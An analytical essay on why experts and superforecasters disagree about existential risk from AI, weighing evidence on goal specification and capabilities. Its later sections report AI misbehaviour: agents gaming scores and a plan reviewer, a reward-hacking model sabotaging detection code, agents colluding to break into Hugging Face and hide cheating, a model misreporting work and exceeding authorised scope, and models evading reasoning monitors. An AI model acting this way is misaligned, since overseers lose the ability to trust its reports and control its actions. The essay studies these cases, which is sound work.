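The answers about lethal technology and alignment fit the two-belief explanation well. Learning that extinction-level technology was coming would make the median sceptic four times more worried but would not change the median concerned participant's level of worry. A solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate by more than 90% but would not change the sceptics' estimate. This makes sense if the concerned participants already assume that powerful AI could kill everyone and are mainly unsure about its goals, while the sceptics mainly doubt that AI could kill everyone.

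But if the sceptics were multiplying probabilities, solving alignment should have lowered their estimates too. If it made misaligned AI ten times less likely, an estimate of 0.1% should fall to 0.01%. Perhaps they didn't bother with hundredths of a percent in a ten-minute forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that the concerned group trusts alignment experts more than the sceptics do, and that the concerned group would choose the experts on this panel.

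For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people who reason as they do would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered whether alignment researchers would change their minds said the answer wouldn't affect their own estimates at all. The study's researchers think participants treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to adopt the majority view. On that interpretation, those sceptics don't trust alignment researchers to recognise good evidence.

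Knowing the answers to several questions would probably help more than knowing one, but the study didn't ask for forecasts on combinations. In its summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Forecasting Research Institute says that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have a single question that would settle most of their disagreement, because if they had one, they would already disagree less. Even a clear answer in 2030 leaves 70 years in which a catastrophe could happen.

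### Goals, killing and timelines

Rosenberg and colleagues sort most of the written arguments into four disputes: how soon sufficiently capable AI will arrive, how common it will be for AI to have goals that lead it to kill everyone, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well people will respond. The second dispute concerns specifying goals, and the third concerns achieving them against opposition. Differences over timelines and human responses might instead explain the disagreement that this report attributes to those two beliefs.

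The dispute about timelines is partly about how well AI could achieve goals. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics explained that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide against using powerful AI or find it too expensive. Apart from the possibility that society decides against using AI, these are mostly reasons to think that even very intelligent AI will have difficulty getting things done. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

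The same survey allows a rough test of how much the AI's goals matter to the disagreement. Participants gave separate probabilities for three ways in which AI might cause extinction by 2100. For AI causing it intentionally, the median was 12% among concerned participants and 0.02% among sceptical ones, a 600-fold difference. The difference was 300-fold for AI causing it unintentionally (3% against 0.01%), but only about 17-fold for people deliberately using AI to cause it (0.5% against 0.03%).

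When people misuse AI, they supply the goal, so the difficulty of giving AI the intended goal hardly matters. If the groups disagreed to the same extent in every case about how hard it is to kill everyone, that disagreement could explain at most a 17-fold difference. Their beliefs about AI's goals would then explain the remaining factor of about 36 between misuse and intentional extinction. This probably overstates the role of specification, since an AI acting alone also has to manage without human help. Still, it suggests a larger role for specification than the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises did.

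The sceptics' comments suggest they had doubts about both. A sceptic with the alias Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other sceptics would find even that too high. The other steps would have to lower that probability 125-fold to reach the group's final median of 0.12%. Blake argued that nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, even if they kill the ones in their kitchen. Several concerned participants replied that an AI could kill people without wanting them dead, by taking all the land, energy and materials they live on.

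Sceptics also pointed to places that would be hard to reach. One mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian city of nearly 10,000 people accessible only by air or sea. Another estimated that more than seven million people live at subsistence level in rural Papua New Guinea, so humanity could survive there even if everyone else died. Pascal, a concerned participant, imagined an AI that first won enough public favour to reshape the world so that few people lived anywhere inaccessible. Others thought it little comfort that people can't imagine how AI could kill everyone, because a superintelligence would think of methods that people can't.

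#### Trust in the human response

Like Carlsmith's reviewers, the two groups disagreed about how well people would respond. James, a sceptic, compared people to an immune system that would react to any AI that began causing harm. Riley, a concerned participant, replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems.

Three concerned participants in this study, though, lowered their estimates because of the public and political reaction to GPT-4, without concluding that goals were easier to set or that AI was weaker. Confidence in people's response to AI should therefore count as a separate cause of disagreement, even if it enters the calculation through the same factor as AI's abilities.

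### Who has to prove what

A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that the sceptics estimated the risk much as Carlsmith had, by multiplying the probabilities of everything that would have to go wrong. The concerned participants did the same for everything that would have to go right, and got a low probability of survival. Teshi called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure". Three sceptics said their biggest disagreement with the other group was about the long chain of steps needed for extinction.

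The two groups also started from base rates that pointed in opposite directions. The sceptics relied on how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group relied on what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species appeared, since large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both patterns are real, and knowing how AI works doesn't settle which one AI will follow.

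The two beliefs alone do not easily explain Blake's position in a recorded call with Wesley, a concerned participant. Wesley asked whether current safeguards were good enough to steer powerful AI or whether people would invent better ones in time. Blake said the current ones didn't seem sufficient and was unsure whether better ones would arrive in time. Blake also took seriously the possibility that AI would become far more capable than people, yet put the risk at about one in a thousand.

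Wesley couldn't see how these views could be consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed this might be fair. Wesley then asked why humans should end up fine in nearly all of those unforeseen futures.

Blake's low estimate seems to come less from confidence about AI's goals or weaknesses than from a general distrust of detailed stories about the future. The earlier tournament also suggests that the disagreement extends beyond AI. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every cause of extinction in the study, including nuclear war and biological threats, although the difference was much larger for AI. Beliefs about how hard it is to align an AI can't explain the difference over nuclear war.

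However, a person's general outlook may shape the two beliefs. A sceptic who has seen many predictions of upheaval fail may conclude that AI will find it hard to transform the world, and so give a low probability to achievement. The two-belief explanation would then describe the last step in this person's reasoning correctly but leave out where the belief came from. FRI's researchers suspect that training, social incentives and personality also matter, though none of these influences would show which group is right about AI. They noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, while some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

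### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed a larger group with simpler questions. He received answers from 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed. Most respondents were academics. He found that their answers clustered around two views, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

Two of Field's statements roughly match the two difficulties. Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. Field's diagram of linked beliefs, which includes only correlations of at least 0.25, links the two statements. That threshold is modest, since at a correlation of 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6%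 of the variation in the other.

Respondents therefore don't treat the questions as fully separate, but that needn't be a mistake. An AI with no goals has no reason to resist being turned off, so anyone who agrees with the first statement has good reason to agree with the second. The statements are also imperfect measures. Someone can believe that AI will have its own goals and that those goals will be the ones its makers intended. Someone else might expect AI to cooperate and so think people can always turn it off, but that expectation is a belief about specification.

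Comparing safety researchers with other academics shows more clearly which beliefs divide experts. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
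| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |

Of Field's nine statements, these groups disagree most about whether catastrophic risks are overstated (a difference of 1.70), which is the disagreement to be explained. Among the beliefs in the table, they disagree most about whether people could stop a badly behaved AI, then about how soon AGI will arrive, and much less about whether AI will have goals or drives of its own. This is thin evidence that the belief about achievement is the more divisive of the two. There were probably only seven safety researchers, since each of their averages matches a whole number divided by seven, and Field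 recruited most of them through a fellowship he had taken part in.

#### Familiarity with the arguments

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) were less likely to think that people could always turn AI off (15% against 41%).

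Familiarity with instrumental convergence is only weakly connected with worry about AI. Its correlation with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety. Field had respondents read one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear difference between the texts in how respondents' views changed.

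FRI's study is a tougher test of whether ignorance explains the disagreement, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could state the other side's case. Their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe still rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance may explain why some engineers dismiss the risk without much thought, but it can't account for disagreement among well-informed people.

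### What counts as a catastrophe?

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides the premises behind opinions about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. FRI's results show how much the definition matters. Its study counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI could rule the world permanently without meeting this definition if enough people and economic activity survived. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than a collapse.

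A reader who commented on FRI's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, but otherwise gave probabilities similar to those of the concerned group. A survey that covered only extinction would make that reader look more sceptical than they were. FRI asked its participants about broader outcomes as well as extinction.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Difference |
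|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 points |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 points |
| Extinction, a halving of the population, or very low well-being, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the outcomes in the row above, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

With a broader definition of catastrophe, the sceptics' risk estimates are no longer hundreds of times lower than the concerned group's, but the gap in percentage points doesn't close. It narrows substantially only when the forecast period extends to the next thousand years, because the sceptics put most of their probability after 2100 and the concerned group puts most of it before. The groups would therefore still disagree about how dangerous this century is, even if they used the same definition.

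### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can base a probability on the record of similar events, on a well-tested theory or on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no suitable record of past cases and no theory that could produce such a number. That leaves judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events this rare and distant.

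FRI's study gives plenty of support to doubts about long-range forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods, and most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years. They also dropped 2% of the answers for being logically incoherent.

Answers to the same question could vary widely. Participants estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% when they had ten minutes to think, which was above their original estimate, and 17% when they had an hour, which was below it. Both answers make some sense, because the deaths would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. Individual estimates ranged from 6% to 90%.

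These results are a good reason to doubt that anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.2% risk, but a weaker reason to ignore the estimates altogether. A government that does nothing because the estimates are unreliable is still acting as if the risk were low, and it has no better evidence for that judgement.

Some decisions also don't require a precise estimate. One of FRI's sceptics thought that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, since both are far too high. Gus agreed that a risk of 1% would be high. People who give very different estimates could therefore support the same inexpensive precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The estimates matter more when a precaution requires a large sacrifice. A long international ban on advanced AI would mean giving up or delaying its benefits, including new medicines, and someone who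 puts the risk at 20% is much more likely to accept that than someone who puts it at 0.12%.

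## How hard has it proved to give AI systems the intended goals?

FRI's participants spent two months arguing mostly about AI systems that don't yet exist. Meanwhile, developers have learned a good deal about whether the systems they build pursue the intended goals. Only some of this evidence should change a forecaster's mind about specification difficulty, because both sides expected the rest.

The standard rule for weighing evidence makes the difference precise:

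new odds = old odds × *P*(result | goals are hard to set) / *P*(result | goals are easy to set).

Here, a pessimist is someone who thinks AI goals are hard to set, and an optimist is someone who thinks they are easy to set, whatever they expect AI to be able to do. If the pessimist gave a 90% chance that new models would cheat on some of their tests, and the optimist gave 80%, then finding such cheating would raise the odds in favour of the pessimist's view by only an eighth. If the pessimist had given a result a 60% chance and the optimist 10%, seeing it would multiply those odds by six.

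### Cheating on the score

*Reward hacking* is when a system gets a high score without doing what the people who designed the scoring wanted, like the hospital AI that shortened the waiting list by deleting patients. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a less harmful case in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. They used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, as researchers. Each agent had to invent a way to train a small language model to behave better, for instance to lie less, and a separate program then scored the trained model.

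The scores were noisy, so the same method could score differently on two runs. Some agents noticed this and resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score. One called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that repeating the run was rational. Suppose a method scores 20 on average, and luck typically moves the result by 2 points either way. The best of ten runs would score about 23, so the agent would rise up the leaderboard without making the model any more honest.

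Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Of those 39, 26 involved re-runs like these. In other cases the agents copied the format of the tests into their training data, or worked out how to word a forbidden plan so that the program reviewing it would approve it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers reported none of them as a winning method.

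This case should barely change the views of optimists or pessimists, because hardly anyone expected the agents never to cheat. Optimists will like the low rate and the checks that worked, but pessimists will reply that a monitor can count only the cheating it catches. Chen and colleagues themselves say that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

Reward hacking, or cheating to get a higher score, varies widely between companies' models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates for leading models, one of the few such results that doesn't come from a developer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%. The highest rates were 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. UA.News'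 *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that models from those two companies had the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions.

If modern training made reward hacking unavoidable, companies using broadly similar methods should have similar rates of it. Their rates differ, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce it. This favours the optimist, but it is less comforting to someone who thinks a single careless developer is enough for a catastrophe. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a warning that such cheating is a bad sign for settings where more is at stake. That may be right, but a model that doesn't cheat in 25 small tests could still cheat when it has more to gain.

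### Learning a goal that matched only in training

A system can learn a different goal from the intended one even when its training score is right. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and it differs from reward hacking, where the score itself is wrong. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in the game CoinRun, but it ran past the coin.

Later work on the same game shows that a little variety in training was enough to prevent this. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of each training level. The agent then went for the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

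It is hard to tell from a score which goal an agent has. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the original way still picked up the coin in 59% of the levels where the coin had moved. A baseline agent did so in 55.5%, and the small difference could have come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The same researchers built an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any rewards there. It turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

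These agents are old and far simpler than a language model. Optimists can say that a little variety in training solved the problem, while pessimists can reply that nobody knows all the confusions to guard against in a language model, which might learn "seem honest to whoever is grading" instead of "be honest". The experiments fit both readings equally well. Evidence about whether varied training also works on systems that can plan might help decide between them.

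### When cheating spreads

MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic found a connection between the two failures in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and feign good behaviour, none of which it had been trained to do. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

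Standard safety training only partly fixed the problem. It used prompts that resembled ordinary chats, and afterwards the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. This repeats the CoinRun pattern in a much more capable system. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. A less obvious remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, apparently because the model no longer learned to treat cheating as part of a generally bad character.

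Pessimists can fairly claim to have expected something like this, since a small flaw in a scoring rule produced hostility that nobody had trained for. Optimists can reasonably answer that the researchers deliberately supplied the cheats and then found three remedies. The result is evidence against the view that mistakes in specifying goals have only small, local effects. It is weaker evidence against the view that people cannot repair such mistakes once they know where to look.

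### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, reward hacking led to a real attack. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability on practice tasks when agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and they reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

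Many of these agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks. Within hours they found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got each answer and fail them for cheating, so most of what they did next was look for a way around that check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

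Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they worked hard to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer. An internal OpenAI model, which the company calls "highly persistent", accounted for most of the activity, and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

An optimist would blame a broken test. OpenAI told the agents to pass, gave many of them no honest way to do it, and used a persistent model. The agents pursued a goal very close to the one they had received and showed little sign of having any goal beyond it. A pessimist would find this worrying because even a goal as modest as passing a test led hundreds of agents to pool their resources, tamper with records and break into another company, much as instrumental convergence predicts.

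The incident should separate the two on one point.

 

Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. This weakens the case for expecting capable models to stay within bounds because they understand what people mean. The incident is much weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is, because most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part in the exchange, and the 700 attackers had been reading one another's messages. Anthropic has separately found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, so tests of one agent at a time may miss part of the problem.

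METR, which employs two of the investigators, wants future inquiries to examine whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs that rewarded it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The optimist's reading would be much stronger if a few faulty training tasks were to blame and removing them solved the problem, while the pessimist's would be much stronger if the behaviour came back in later models.

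The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and did not examine whether its safeguards worked. To read some 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. One of them, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

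### A model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's own tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking first.

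NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. The two changes may be related, because training that rewards a model for not giving up could easily also reward it for ignoring a limit that stands in its way. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unusually persistent too. OpenAI hasn't confirmed a link between the two changes.

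The decision to hold the product back is weak evidence about specification because it fits both optimistic and pessimistic views. The company found the fault before release, but it is one of the best-funded developers in the world, and its newer model was still less honest than the older one. What happened next is more useful for choosing between the two views.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That precaution makes it harder for a model to do damage but doesn't change its goals.

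OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives a mixed picture of the model's goals. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks OpenAI is losing ground if scores merely stay the same, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. An optimist could answer that OpenAI fixed enough in seven weeks to ship a model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison.

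### Ordinary obedience and automated repairs

Most people who ask a language model for a summary or a piece of code get roughly what they wanted. Based on its own tests, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as broadly well aligned, with low rates of undesirable behaviour. Optimists would predict this, but pessimists such as Yudkowsky also expect good behaviour in familiar situations, so everyday obedience does little to settle the dispute.

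Chen and colleagues' main result is a better test. Their automated researchers tackled ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking itself, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method could use about half an hour of training on one chip. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one a method had closed:

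closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model whose honesty rate rises from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. Because a geometric mean multiplies the results, a method scored zero overall if it closed none of the gap on at least one test.

For all ten problems, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. As in CoinRun, variety mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on a single test.

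The improvement varied widely. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that its agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the best human proposals closed 20%. For flattery, two runs of the full system closed only 23% and 29%. The comparison with humans is also lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the 28 human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

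The repairs may have made the models worse at following precise instructions. Scores for this skill fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Those falls were within the margin of error, but the check was too coarse to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Even so, this is the result that should trouble a pessimist most. Bensinger doubted that AI assistants would help much with alignment, but they made quick, cheap and measurable progress on these problems. A pessimist can still say that people had already found these problems and knew how to measure them. Chen and colleagues agree that the result may not extend to research that is hard to check. The study is also Anthropic's own, and as an AI developer it has an interest in showing that AI can help make AI safe.

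### Would the results hold for much more capable AI?

Forecasters care mainly about systems that could overpower people, and nobody has tested one. In the closest experiment in Chen and colleagues' study, a weaker model trained a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also found that AI agents beat human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.

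This supports MacAskill's hope that each generation of AI could help align the next. But the two Claude models were almost equally capable (156 and 158 on a common index), and the researchers didn't check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks. They also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than ability, because the failures that matter may show up only during work that lasts days.

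Fewer failures don't necessarily mean less danger, either. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, as quoted in hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card. Both can be true, because

expected harm = chance of acting badly × harm if it does.

If the chance of harm falls fivefold while the possible harm grows tenfold, the expected harm doubles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and notes that the company had rated the more capable Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same rating but added that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5*. A pessimist and an optimist can both accept such a rating, since it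 covers one model's present abilities as well as its goals.

These ratings are developers' judgements of their own products. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that some of its reassurances go beyond the evidence. The post doesn't claim the model is unsafe.

Some of the reassurance also depends on models having limited abilities. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of it, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. This claim concerns the model's ability to achieve goals, and it gets weaker as models improve, even if their goals stay the same.

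Models that recognise tests cause a related problem. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *m* when it thinks a situation is real, recognises a fraction *r* of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will then observe a rate of

*m* × (1 − *r*).

For a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, an observed misbehaviour rate of 0.8% would mean a true rate of 1.6% if it recognised half the tests, and 16% if it recognised 95% of them. Nobody knows what share of the tests GPT-6.2 Astra recognised. The assumption of perfect behaviour is also too simple, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved even though they knew they were in a test.

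A model might also behave well in training to influence what it becomes. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, without prompting, about how its present actions might shape its future self through training (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Misaligned!*). Such reasoning appeared in only one or two of every thousand runs, and some of it was about avoiding bad behaviour that training might reinforce. But a model must be able to reason this way before it can feign good behaviour effectively, so a pessimist would expect such reasoning to become more common, while an optimist would want to know which goals the model was protecting.

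## How hard has it proved for AI systems to achieve goals in the world?

An AI's abilities limit how much harm it can do with the wrong goal, so forecasters also need evidence about how well AI systems achieve goals. Most of that evidence comes from cases where people want the AI to succeed. Researchers know much less about whether AI systems can succeed against opposition, as a forcible takeover would require.

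### Why acting is harder than solving puzzles

AI now solves some problems that hardly any person can, but tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using OpenAI's own supporting software. It scored 62.7% with neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The test's organisers caution that even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. Their puzzles are closed worlds in which the same move always has the same effect, and the real world is much more open-ended.

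Real jobs are also long, and the more steps there are, the more likely the AI is to make a mistake somewhere. But a mistake ruins the job only if nobody fixes it. If the AI gets a share *r* of steps right and repairs a share *d* of its mistakes, its chance of completing *n* steps is

(1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table shows the result when *r* is 99%.

| Share of mistakes the AI repairs | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
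|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An AI that corrects nine in ten of its mistakes can do a job ten times as long as one that corrects none, with the same chance of success. Getting better at correcting mistakes could produce what looks like a sudden jump in ability, even if the AI makes them as often as before. Someone who expects compounding errors to hold AI back for decades must also believe that AI will stay bad at correcting them.

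An AI has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. When a program crashes, its author knows immediately that something is wrong. A company that enters the wrong market may take two years to find out, and even then may not know whether to blame the plan or the economy. Slow or ambiguous feedback also makes AI harder to train. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, but that this method is difficult to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

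Even an AI that never made a mistake would face some obstacles. It could design a cancer drug in an afternoon and still have to wait months to see whether patients' tumours shrink. A storm or an election could upset a plan that was sensible when the AI made it. People also react to what an AI does. A trading strategy stops making money once competitors copy it, and surgeons can ignore an AI's timetable if they dislike it.

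### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take to complete it. METR has an AI attempt many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to those human times. The AI's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This differs from how long the AI can run, because an AI may finish a day's human work in minutes.

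In spring 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

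The individual values are much less certain than the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimates for the rest. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. A model that cheats on a test is pursuing the wrong goal, but it can look better at achieving goals than it is.

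Equal multiples on METR's time-horizon chart don't represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

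#### Success half the time

Most jobs require succeeding at more than half of one's tasks, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In 2025, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours.

If an AI were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32). The real gaps are wider, which suggests that some tasks are difficult for AI for reasons other than their length. On the kind of curve METR uses,

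odds of success = (*H* / *T*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *H* is the 50% horizon, *T* is the length of the task, and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply a *k* of about 0.8. Extending its curve to 99% success gives tasks of about half a minute. That is too far along the curve to take literally, but it shows why the same model can seem astonishing in a demonstration and too unreliable to leave alone.

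### AI at work

Companies have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at their own staff's work. In *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing some of the software that runs finished models.

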